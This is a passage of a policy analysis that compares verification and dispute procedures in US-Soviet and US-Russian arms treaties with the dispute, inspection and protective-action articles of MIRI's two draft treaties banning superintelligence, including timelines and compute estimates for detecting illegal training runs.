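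The United States applied stronger pressure by refusing to conclude any further agreement on strategic arms while the violation remained, as a briefing paper quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* shows. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that he would remove the radar without conditions. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) dates the first evidence of dismantling to May 1990, almost seven years after the discovery.

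Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo on what to ask for in exchange. Shevardnadze also gave parliament a more convincing explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989): the decision would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic arms. Gorbachev wanted that agreement, and he had not ordered the radar, so he could give the radar up more easily than the leaders who had.

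### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed their existing ones, and inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. After that, each side had to detect violations with its own satellites and other intelligence.

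The Obama administration began raising its suspicions with Russia in 2013. In July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. The Trump administration first publicly named the missile, the 9M729, in late 2017.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the accusation against Russia depended on combining two sets of flight tests. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land to a range above 500 kilometres, provided the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American intelligence said Russia had tested the 9M729 this way, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned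 range.

Russia denied the charge and at first did not acknowledge that the missile existed. After the United States named it, Russia said it was an upgraded version of a permitted missile and had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range. Russia charged in turn that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defense site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles as well as interceptors.

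The United States took the dispute to the Special Verification Commission in November 2016, and the commission met again in December 2017, but neither meeting made progress. By then the United States had given Russia the names of companies that built the missile and the coordinates of its tests. According to press reports, Russia had begun deploying the missile. The commission met 31 times in all, the last in December 2017, according to Topychkanov and Davis in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*.

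In October 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. European allies persuaded him to give Russia 60 days to comply. At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the Americans showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected the offer and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment.

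Russia went ahead with a display near Moscow on 23 January. Officers showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile canister, and said the 9M729 was longer than the permitted version because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, NATO and the EU declined to attend, according to RFE/RL.

The Americans had a good technical reason to dismiss the event, since nobody can tell how far a missile can fly by looking at its canister. Topychkanov and Davis add that it was unclear whether the canister even held a 9M729. But by staying away and insisting on the missile's destruction, the United States gave up a chance to ask for better evidence, such as measurements of the fuel tank and engine. These might have narrowed the disagreement over range, though Russia could have presented a modified missile.

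The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended its participation, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the kind the treaty had banned, firing it from an Mk-41 launcher. This made Russia's counter-charge about the launchers in Romania look more plausible, although the Pentagon said those launchers had a different configuration.

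The public never saw the flight data behind the American accusation. NATO's members endorsed the accusation in December 2018, and later evidence supports it. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukrainian territory, and that one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a reason to make this charge, but a flight that long would far exceed the range Russia had claimed.

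### New START loses its commission

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Its commission met in April and November 2019, and the United States was generally satisfied with Russia's compliance that year. The United States had converted 56 missile launchers on submarines and 41 heavy bombers to non-nuclear use, but Russia complained that it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. The commission did not settle the complaint, but the two governments extended the treaty in 2021 for five years.

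The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020. The commission met for the last time in October 2021, four months before Russia invaded Ukraine. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working on equal terms. The two sides arranged a commission meeting in Cairo for that November to discuss resuming inspections, but Russia called it off the day before.

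In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach of New START for refusing the inspections and the meeting. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, so each side had to rely on its own intelligence to count the other's weapons.

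New START expired on 5 February 2026 and has not been replaced. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement. That period ran out in August, when the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Washington wanted a better deal that included China.

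Vesti reported that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, claimed in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. If true, the American plans would support part of Russia's old complaint about converted bombers. Russia had no agreed place to raise the issue because there was no commission.

The Kremlin's spokesman said on 28 September that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Such a statement does not limit weapons or give the countries a way to check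 each other's.

### Agreement between equals

The disputes of the 1970s were easier to settle quietly because the Soviet Union could explain its silos and the United States could shrink its shelters without giving up an important weapon, and because satellites could check the results. The range of a cruise missile is much harder to see from a satellite, and the only remedy the United States would accept was for Russia to destroy a missile it had already deployed.

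A commission of two equals cannot force either side to make such a sacrifice. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the pressure came from outside the commission, because the Soviet leadership wanted a new arms treaty. The United States had no comparable offer to make over the 9M729. Russia had threatened to leave the INF Treaty as early as 2007, according to NTI (2019), so the US threat to end it may not have put much pressure on Moscow.

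Outside judges would not necessarily have done better. Soviet officials knew by 1986 that the radar broke the rules, so they would have learned nothing new from a verdict. A verdict could have helped other governments, though, because they see little of the evidence in a private dispute between two powers. The US-China council in MIRI's second draft treaty could have the same problem.

Washington and Moscow accepted the commissions because each had an equal say. Neither would have let other countries vote on its nuclear forces, and each could bring a complaint without fear of being outvoted. But when talks failed, the accuser had to either tolerate the violation or abandon limits that also bound the other side. The United States tolerated the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for six years and kept the ABM Treaty. It left the INF Treaty after about six years of complaints, and Russia was then free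 to build as many 9M729 missiles as it liked.

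## The dispute article in MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence

The commissions between Washington and Moscow gave each side an equal say, while the chemical and nuclear organisations let a group of governments vote. MIRI has drafted an agreement on superintelligence in one version of each kind. Both drafts forbid members to build superintelligence, which they define as an AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article XI sets out almost the same dispute procedure for suspected violations in both drafts, but the councils that decide these disputes are very different.

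### A council of fifteen or a council of two

The book version appeared in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference, an executive council and a technical secretariat, a structure MIRI took from the OPCW. Like the UN Security Council, the executive council would have 15 members, five permanent and ten elected for two-year terms. The permanent members would be the same five states, but they would have no veto, and a majority could approve an inspection. MIRI admits in the annotations that its writers "are not well-versed in international law" and expects governments to negotiate the real text.

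Scher and colleagues published the US-China version in November 2025. Its executive council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must approve an inspection. There is no conference. A Coalition Technical Body acts as the technical secretariat, and the council's members pay its whole regular budget, so either power could weaken it by withholding money. Other states can join the agreement, and the council can invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote unless the council gives them a seat. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two powers.

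Scher and colleagues give several reasons for starting so small. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them. Fewer members can change the rules faster as the technology changes. Each power would also want to check the other with its own intelligence services, and would give up less independence than by joining a large organisation. In the annotations to the book version, MIRI mentions a two-power treaty as an alternative and concedes that a central agency needs more trust between its members. It chose the larger body to show what a treaty could look like if governments around the world had recognised the danger.

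Scher and colleagues published the latest version in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026. It keeps the two-member council and the same limits on training. It refers readers to the longer online paper for the treaty articles, so the November 2025 text of Article XI is still current.

The US-China version is also called an agreement instead of a treaty, and it mostly uses the plain present tense in place of "shall". Governments often avoid "shall" when they do not want a text to bind them. But the US-China version has parties and a date of entry into force, so it is probably meant to be binding.

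### Five days to answer

Under Article XI, any party can raise concerns about another party's conduct, including about "ambiguous situations" that may have an innocent explanation. The concerned party notifies the suspected state, the director-general and the executive council. The suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

The clarification rules of the chemical convention and the test ban do not require an acknowledgement. The requirement is useful because a state that stays silent for a day and a half gives an early sign that it may not cooperate. It is unclear from the text whether the five days run from the notice or from the acknowledgement. The notice is the more natural reading, but a state that wanted more time could claim that they run from the acknowledgement, which would give it up to six and a half days.

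The five-day limit falls between the chemical convention's ten days and the test ban's 48 hours. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the limit is short because digital developments spread quickly, and adds that even five days may be too long. It mentions only the chemical convention's limit, although the test ban's would have been a better precedent for a drafter worried about speed. But a government may need several days to find out what a private company is doing in one of its data centres.

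Article XI of the draft requires only "clarification", while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires an answer full enough to settle the doubt. Even under that stricter wording, Russia replied to 45 states with counter-questions. A state could do the same under the draft and have a better claim to have met its duty.

Article XI also has no private first step, because the council learns of every formal concern immediately. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty, one government can question another without telling the organisation. Governments could still talk informally, as Britain did about chemical declarations, but Article XI's 36-hour and five-day limits would not apply to those talks.

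### What the council can do

If the answer does not resolve the issue, the concerned state may ask the council to help adjudicate and clarify it. The council must share any appropriate information it has. It can also have the technical staff collect more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend ways to resolve the matter. The concerned state can request a challenge inspection at this point.

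If the council determines that a state has violated the agreement, it can take action against that state. Article XI lists four kinds of measure, without ruling out others:

- requiring more monitoring of the state's AI activities, or tighter restrictions on them
- requiring the state to give up AI hardware
- calling for sanctions
- recommending that parties take protective actions under Article XII

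None of the OPCW's penalties closely resembles the demand that a state surrender hardware. Losing its vote did Syria little harm, whereas losing AI chips would directly reduce a state's ability to train a prohibited model. But the council has no force of its own to seize the chips. If the state refused to hand them over, the council would have to rely on other governments to impose sanctions or take more drastic action.

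The article sets no time limit for any of the council's decisions. It also omits several steps that the chemical convention provides for a state whose doubts remain unresolved. It does not provide for a second formal question to the suspected state, and it has no equivalent of the rule, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, that lets a state seek a special session of the conference if its doubt remains after 60 days. The conference in the book version can hold special sessions, but it can consider only compliance matters that the council reports to it. A state whose complaint the council ignored would therefore have no clear way to bring it before the full membership.

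Other articles in the book version handle delay better than Article XI does. A government must report a medium-sized training run before it starts, and if the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, though the agency can extend the period. In both versions, the director-general can change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Article XI sets no default outcome if the council cannot decide, so a dispute can stay open for years.

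One sentence in the book version directs the council to seek consensus on "matters of substance" and to vote if it has found none after 24 hours. The more natural reading is that this does not cover disputes, because the sentence is part of the rules on technical changes and ends by explaining how the council accepts or rejects "the changes". A state in a hurry could still argue that it covers disputes too, which would fill the gap.

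### Inspections under Article X

A party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. The council can also act on an analysis by the organisation's own staff, who collect declarations, intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers. A case can therefore begin without an accusation from a government, as at the IAEA.

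The council can propose an inspection, ask for more information or decide to do nothing. If it calls for an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours, much sooner than under the chemical convention. While the inspectors wait, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This is stricter than the chemical convention's rule, which makes sense for AI because someone could carry out a trained model on a small storage device.

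The chemical convention has pages of rules on perimeters, covered equipment and access to sensitive rooms. Under Article X of the book version, inspectors are to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on only what is pertinent to the treaty. This leaves open the hardest practical question, which is what counts as pertinent when a host and an inspector may disagree. Inspectors might need to see the code and data of a company or a military laboratory to find out whether a cluster is training a forbidden model.

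The choice of inspectors could also cause delay, because both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. The organisation is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would reduce the delay if states approved the names in advance. The OPCW's director-general likewise draws up a special list for challenge inspections, according to the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. But MIRI's text does not stop a suspected state from withdrawing its approval after the council has called for an inspection, and the 24-hour limit would have little effect if there were no team that both states accepted.

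No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit. That looks generous given that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, but it might not be enough in the first months of an AI treaty, when governments would still be searching for hidden chips. A rival could also use up a state's 20 inspections by requesting them on weak suspicions, and neither article penalises frivolous requests.

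The two versions differ most in their voting rules. Article X of the book version requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which would be eight of the 15 members. The suspected state could vote if it had a seat, because the council's voting rules do not exclude it. In the US-China version, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either founding power could block an inspection of itself or a close partner.

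The draft also leaves unclear whether a state must ask for clarification before it can get an inspection. Article XI mentions an inspection only as something to request after an answer fails to resolve the issue. Article X lets parties request one without mentioning any earlier step. The text favors a direct right to request an inspection, since Article X contains its own complete procedure. But governments have argued over the same question under the chemical convention and the test ban, which both address it explicitly.

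### Protective actions under Article XII

Article XII lets a single state act without the council's permission. If there is credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, any party may take "necessary and proportionate" action to stop it. The action can be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips or a military strike on a data centre. The target may be a state that never joined the agreement, or one that has left. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, four times as long as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and help the other parties make sure it can no longer develop dangerous AI.

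Article XII of the book version describes such actions as a last resort. A state should first try milder means such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians and may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

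The duty to try milder means first does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could leave the duty with little effect, because a large cluster can exceed the training limit within days, so a state that suspects an illegal run will almost always be able to claim that time is short.

The council reviews each action afterwards, and in the book version it also reports to the conference. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the measures in Article XI against the state that acted. In the book version, a majority could impose these measures even on a permanent member. In the US-China version, if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, the council could not condemn the strike without American agreement or approve it without Chinese agreement.

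Scher and colleagues argue that states will act in self-defense whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down the conditions for doing so. They think a clear threat will deter violations and that explicit conditions may prevent some abuse. Israel and the United States bombed Iran without any such clause, which gives the argument some support. But an attacker could also cite a written permission to justify a strike, and the draft does not define "credible evidence" or require the attacker to show it to anyone beforehand.

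The clause may also be legally ineffective. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Governments disagree about how far this covers attacks that have not yet happened, and training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The parties cannot solve the problem by agreeing on a wider right among themselves. The legal scholar Koplow (2016) considered a similar nuclear disarmament treaty, which would let a body without vetoes authorise military force. He argued that the Charter rules this out, because its Article 103 places it above other treaties. The problem is greatest for states outside the AI agreement, which would not have consented to any of its terms.

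Article XII could also discourage states from declaring their chips. Both versions require members to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a limited number of declared sites. MIRI's annotations list as an advantage that other states could destroy the chips more easily there, and cite the bombing of Iran's two enrichment sites. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to keep some chips at undeclared sites.

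### A suspected cluster, step by step

Suppose State A sees unusual electricity use at a warehouse in State B and learns that a shipment of chips has disappeared. State A suspects an undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $30 million at 2025 prices. At full speed, the cluster would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under 12 days. Real training runs are slower, and at half speed the cluster would need a little over three weeks.

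The steps and their limits would be these:

| Step | Time limit | Book version | US-China version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B acknowledges A's notice | 36 hours | No vote | No vote |
| B provides clarification | 5 days | No vote | No vote |
| The council decides whether to inspect | None | Majority of 15 | US and China agree |
| B admits the inspectors | 24 hours after the council's call | No vote | No vote |
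| The inspectors report | None | No vote | No vote |
| The council decides whether B broke the agreement | None | Majority | US and China agree |
| The council chooses measures | None | Majority | US and China agree |

When State A notifies B, Article XI requires it to share only its concern, not all its evidence. This protects an informant inside the warehouse, whom Article X also shields from retaliation and offers asylum. But the notice also warns B, which then has five days to answer. The agreement gives nobody the right to watch the exits during that time. A thousand chips fit into 125 eight-chip servers, which a few trucks could take away.

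B might have an innocent explanation, such as that the warehouse contains ordinary servers, or chips on their way to a declared site. B might instead admit to having the chips but deny that they form a cluster, for example because they are in separate buildings in groups of fewer than 16, with only slow connections between them. The parties would then disagree about what the definition of a cluster means, and inspectors could not settle that by measuring the connections. The agreement forbids splitting up chips to evade the rules, so A would have to show why B had arranged them that way.

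If B's answer is evasive, A asks the council on the fifth day for an inspection, which needs eight votes in the book version. If the council agreed the same day, inspectors could enter on the sixth day, when a run at half speed would have completed about a quarter of the permitted training. But if the council deliberated for another two and a half weeks, the run would pass the limit before inspectors arrived. A cluster of 5,000 chips would pass it in less than five days, before B had to answer.

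Inspectors who arrive late could still find the chips, and perhaps records of what the chips had been used for. Article V requires states to declare their clusters, so keeping one undeclared is a violation whether or not it has been used to train anything illegal. The council could order B to hand over the hardware, but it could not be sure of recovering a finished model, because B could have copied the file.

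State A could save the first five days by going straight to Article X, if the council accepted that reading. A would still have to wait for the council to act, and one of the members would probably tell B about the request.

In the US-China version, the two powers could approve an inspection within hours if both suspect B, faster than a council of 15 is likely to. If B is a close partner of China, the United States has to persuade China to allow the inspection. If B is China or the United States, the inspection needs B's own consent, so either power could block an inspection of itself, even one requested by a smaller state.

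MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could be neutral in a dispute between two states other than the founding powers, if neither was a close partner of a founding power. But the agreement most needs to handle disputes between Washington and Beijing, and there the accuser and the accused would be the only judges, as in the old US-Soviet commissions.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with other checks. The technical body must give both powers all the information it receives, unfiltered. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present before a medium-sized training run can start, and each must approve it in writing. If the United States suspected a violation at a declared Chinese site, it might already have inspectors there. These checks would settle many smaller doubts without a formal dispute, but they would help much less with undeclared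 sites.

A blocked inspection would also be some evidence of a violation. An innocent government may refuse inspectors to protect military secrets, but it knows that a refusal will deepen suspicion. The agreement attaches no consequence to a refusal, whereas under the IAEA's rules a state's failure to let inspectors verify its material can itself lead to a referral. After a refusal under the agreement, the suspecting power could accept the uncertainty, keep looking with its satellites and spies, or decide that it already had enough evidence for a protective action.

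To justify an attack on B under Article XII, State A would need credible evidence of an illegal training run or of a plan for one. The draft presumes that a state is trying to build superintelligence if its unauthorised AI development exceeds the training limits, and merely having a cluster does not meet that test. That evidence would be hard to get without an inspection.

### How closely the draft follows its precedents

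MIRI says in both versions, in almost the same words, that it modeled Article XI on Articles IX, XII and XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It correctly says that Article IX requires an answer within ten days, but its comparisons with the other two articles have problems.

Article XII of the convention empowers the conference to recommend remedies, including sanctions, when a violation may seriously damage the treaty's purpose, and requires it to bring grave cases to the United Nations. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mistakenly assigns both roles to the executive council, which has narrower powers of its own under Article VIII.

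The mistake hides an important change in who decides. In Syria's case, the OPCW's council set the deadline and the full conference imposed the penalty. Under MIRI's Article XI, one council can approve the inspection, find the violation and choose the penalty. This would be much faster, but a state that lost could complain that as few as eight governments, or only two in the US-China version, had decided everything.

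MIRI also says that it modelled the council's role in disputes on Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets that treaty's council help settle a dispute "by whatever means it deems appropriate". But Article XIV covers legal disputes, which the convention keeps separate from suspected cheating. MIRI's Article XI handles both in one procedure. That makes the text simpler and avoids the conflict Lang feared between a lawsuit and an inspection, but it leaves a council of governments to decide legal questions such as what counts as a cluster. The annotations mention referring cases to the International Court of Justice, but the article has no provision for it.

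The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, adopted in 2024, has only a legal procedure for settling disputes. States that disagree about how to interpret or apply it must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the conference of its parties. The convention has no inspectors and no equivalent of the five-day limit. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so its members have less reason to fear that a slow answer will let a rival finish a dangerous project.

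The resemblance is weakest for inspections. MIRI says that it modelled Article X on the chemical convention's challenge inspections and quotes each state's right to request one, but it does not mention that these inspections need no approval from the convention's council. Both versions of MIRI's draft require approval, as the test ban treaty does. The US-China version also gives the suspected power a veto, which neither the chemical convention nor the test ban treaty allows.

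Scher and colleagues also compare their two-member council to the "NPT's Board of Governors", meaning the IAEA's board. The comparison comes from the book version, where it fits reasonably well because the council decides by majority vote, as the board does on most matters, but it does not fit a council whose two members can block each other. They also cite the INF Treaty and the START agreements, which are much better precedents for an arrangement between two rivals.

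On North Korea, they write that the IAEA required a special inspection "in response to provided intelligence". They leave out the agency's own samples, which had already exposed the discrepancy. The omission matters for AI because, while inspectors can find traces of plutonium in a building, they have no established way to find traces of an old training run. An AI agency would depend more on what governments and whistleblowers chose to tell it.

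Scher and colleagues write that earlier agreements show such mechanisms to be politically and practically feasible, but do not guarantee that they will work for AI. The claim of feasibility may be too strong for challenge inspections. States have agreed to them on paper, but it is still unknown whether a government would accept the political consequences of using one.

### Whether states would wait

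The main purpose of the short deadlines is to prevent unnecessary attacks. Scher and colleagues call the timetable "aggressive" and hope it is fast enough that states will wait for a ruling before taking protective actions. They add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

The aim is sensible, but the deadlines apply to the wrong part of the process to achieve it. The draft sets deadlines for the suspected state's answer and for inspectors' entry once the council has agreed, but none for the council's ruling. A government that believed a rival was days away from a dangerous AI would have to decide how long to wait for a ruling the council has no duty to reach.

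Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, just before a scheduled round of talks, suggests that even a fixed date may not be enough to prevent one. Supporters of MIRI's draft believe that a single successful violation could kill everyone. A state that shares this belief will tolerate less delay than one that fears a rival's first nuclear bomb, and it will be more likely to attack on weak evidence. The state it attacks may have nuclear weapons.

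## What the cases share, and which rules an AI treaty would have to change

MIRI's two drafts borrow most of their steps from older treaties, but those treaties differ on how fast a suspected state must answer and who can send inspectors:

| Regime | Time to answer | Who approves or stops an inspection | Who makes the finding | Heaviest measure | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it | Executive council or conference | Collective measures, referral to the UN | Formal questions, one suspension of rights and one set of collective measures, but no challenge inspection |
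| Nuclear test ban | 48 hours | 30 of 51 council members must approve | Executive council or conference | Collective measures, referral to the UN | None, because the treaty is not in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No limit | No inspectors, but the Security Council may investigate | No standing body | Complaint to the Security Council | Two formal meetings and one complaint |
| IAEA safeguards | No general limit | Agency staff ask, and the Board can demand access | Board of Governors, by majority | Referral to the Security Council | Several findings and referrals, and one special inspection that the state refused |
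| US-Soviet and US-Russian commissions | No limit | No vote, but some treaties gave each side inspection rights | Each government for itself | Withdrawal | Many meetings, the last in 2021 |
| MIRI, book version | 5 days | 8 of 15 council members must approve | Executive council, by majority | Protective actions, up to military force | No state has adopted it |
| MIRI, US-China version | 5 days | Both powers must approve | Both powers together | Protective actions, up to military force | No state has adopted it |

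Governments have asked questions or held meetings in every regime that took effect, but they have hardly ever tried to force an inspection of a suspected site. An AI treaty would need its inspections to work within weeks, so it would rely most on forced inspections, the step governments have tried least.

### Deadlines and the length of a training run

A cluster with more chips can finish a forbidden run sooner, so each deadline for a state's answer corresponds to a minimum cluster size. An H100-equivalent working at half its top speed performs 495 trillion operations a second, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ a day. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by that daily figure and by the number of days a state has to answer gives the number of chips in the smallest cluster that could finish before the deadline. Scher and colleagues also set a limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model), which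 a tenth as many chips could reach in the same time.

| Time to answer | Chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cost of those chips at 2025 prices | Chips for 10²³ FLOP of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days (chemical convention) | 2,300 | $73 million | 230 |
| 5 days (MIRI's drafts) | 4,700 | $146 million | 470 |
| 48 hours (test ban) | 11,700 | $365 million | 1,200 |

These figures are for calculations with 16-bit numbers, which the draft uses to define an H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers in their estimates. An H100 does 8-bit calculations about twice as fast, so half as many chips would be enough.

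Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Larger clusters are easier to find but leave less time to act. At half speed, a cluster of 10,000 would finish a forbidden run in 56 hours, whereas one of 1,000 would need weeks.

Cutting the deadline from five days to 48 hours would help only against clusters of 4,700 to 11,700 chips, and only if the accuser noticed the run on the day it began. If the accuser noticed two weeks later, a cluster of just over 1,200 chips could finish the run before an answer was due under the five-day deadline. A shorter deadline also achieves little if governments then spend days deliberating, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research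 institute RAND.

Two deadlines for a government's answer would suit AI better. A government should be able to report within 48 hours whether a site holds AI chips, how many there are and who runs them. It may need the full five days to find out what a company has been training. Missing the first deadline could then be grounds for an immediate inspection, whereas Article XI sets no consequence for a late answer.

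### Stopping the run during the dispute

None of the treaties in the table obliges a state to stop a disputed activity just because another state has asked about it. Pauses have come later, through bargaining, as when Iran suspended enrichment during its talks with the Europeans. A hidden stock of nerve agent is about as dangerous after ten days of correspondence as it was before, but a training run gets closer to completion every day, and once it finishes, its operator has a model that can be copied.

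Baker and colleagues include a pause among a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspecting body would first ask for clarification, then concentrate its checks on the suspect site, then use more intrusive methods. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state shut down some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. It could also impose a partial penalty, to stop a state from committing several doubtful violations that add up to a serious one.

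Other articles of the US-China version already contain three rules that could stop a run:

- The technical body can pause an approved training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour.
- A state that discovers an illegal run must report it and halt it.
- If the technical body cannot be sure that chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or instruments must confirm that they stay off.

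The rule on switching off chips comes closest to what the parties would need in a dispute, but a formal complaint under Article XI does not trigger it. Any council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, so China or the United States could cancel an order to switch off its own chips.

Under a better rule, once a state formally complained about a declared cluster, the operator would have to let inspectors check the current work immediately or switch the chips off until they could. An innocent operator could avoid this pause by cooperating. The pause should lapse after a fixed period unless the council extends it, since otherwise a state could keep a rival's cluster shut down just by filing a complaint.

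Idle chips are expensive, but the cost is small compared with the stakes MIRI describes. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that price, five idle days would cost about $1.1 million for 4,700 chips and $24 million for 100,000. Customers who depend on the service could lose much more.

If a state denies that a cluster exists, a pause cannot help, so the priority is to keep the evidence in place. MIRI's drafts allow officials to watch the exits only after the council has called for an inspection. Starting that watch on the day of the complaint would make it harder to remove the chips, and would intrude less than sending inspectors inside. The operator should also have to stop deleting records once the complaint is made. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might keep some records of model use for only a few days, so these could be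 gone before the answer was due.

### Evidence about training

Inspectors would have to establish that a state's declared work is legal and accurately described, and that the state is not doing other large-scale work in secret. No single kind of evidence can show both.

A chip register would do for AI what accounts of nuclear material do for the IAEA. Under the US-China version, each state must list the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters, and update the list at least every 90 days. It must announce transfers 14 days ahead and count broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. The register would show where chips should be but not what they are doing, and 260 H100-equivalents running at half speed could complete a forbidden run between two updates.

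Inspectors can estimate the total amount of computation from power meters and other sensors that show how hard the chips are working. The estimate is less reliable in a data centre that mixes chips of different ages, because older chips use more electricity for the same work. A meter also cannot show which model is being trained.

To check the declared work, inspectors need the operator's records, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training. They can choose part of the work at random, run it again on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the declared work accounts for all the computation the sensors measured, the chips had no spare capacity for a hidden run.

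The comparison is complicated because the same program can give slightly different results when chips add numbers in a different order. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exactly repeating the work of a finished model, and think engineers could remove all of them fairly easily. They are less confident about detecting fake code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

Devices attached to the cables between chips could provide another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's incoming and outgoing data without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, and inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was legal. Security features inside the chips could eventually log the work directly. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues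 expected that developing versions able to resist covert tampering by a state would take another two to five years.

Simpler measures could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances as highly feasible in under two years, since existing fences and cameras would probably suffice if both sides could watch them. Large AI projects also employ hundreds of people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies periodically send relevant employees to a building secured by the inspecting side. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had talked. A state might still find enough loyal staff to keep a violation secret, or tell each employee too little to recognise it.

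In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that interviews and whistleblower programmes needed relatively little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until research had advanced considerably. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that many measures appear in several of them. This overlap is useful for negotiators, but only trials against skilled cheats can show whether the measures work.

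### A shared network like the test ban's

The test ban's stations let outside scientists challenge the American account of the Kara Sea tremor. An AI treaty could create something similar, but only with instruments inside declared data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent. It collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

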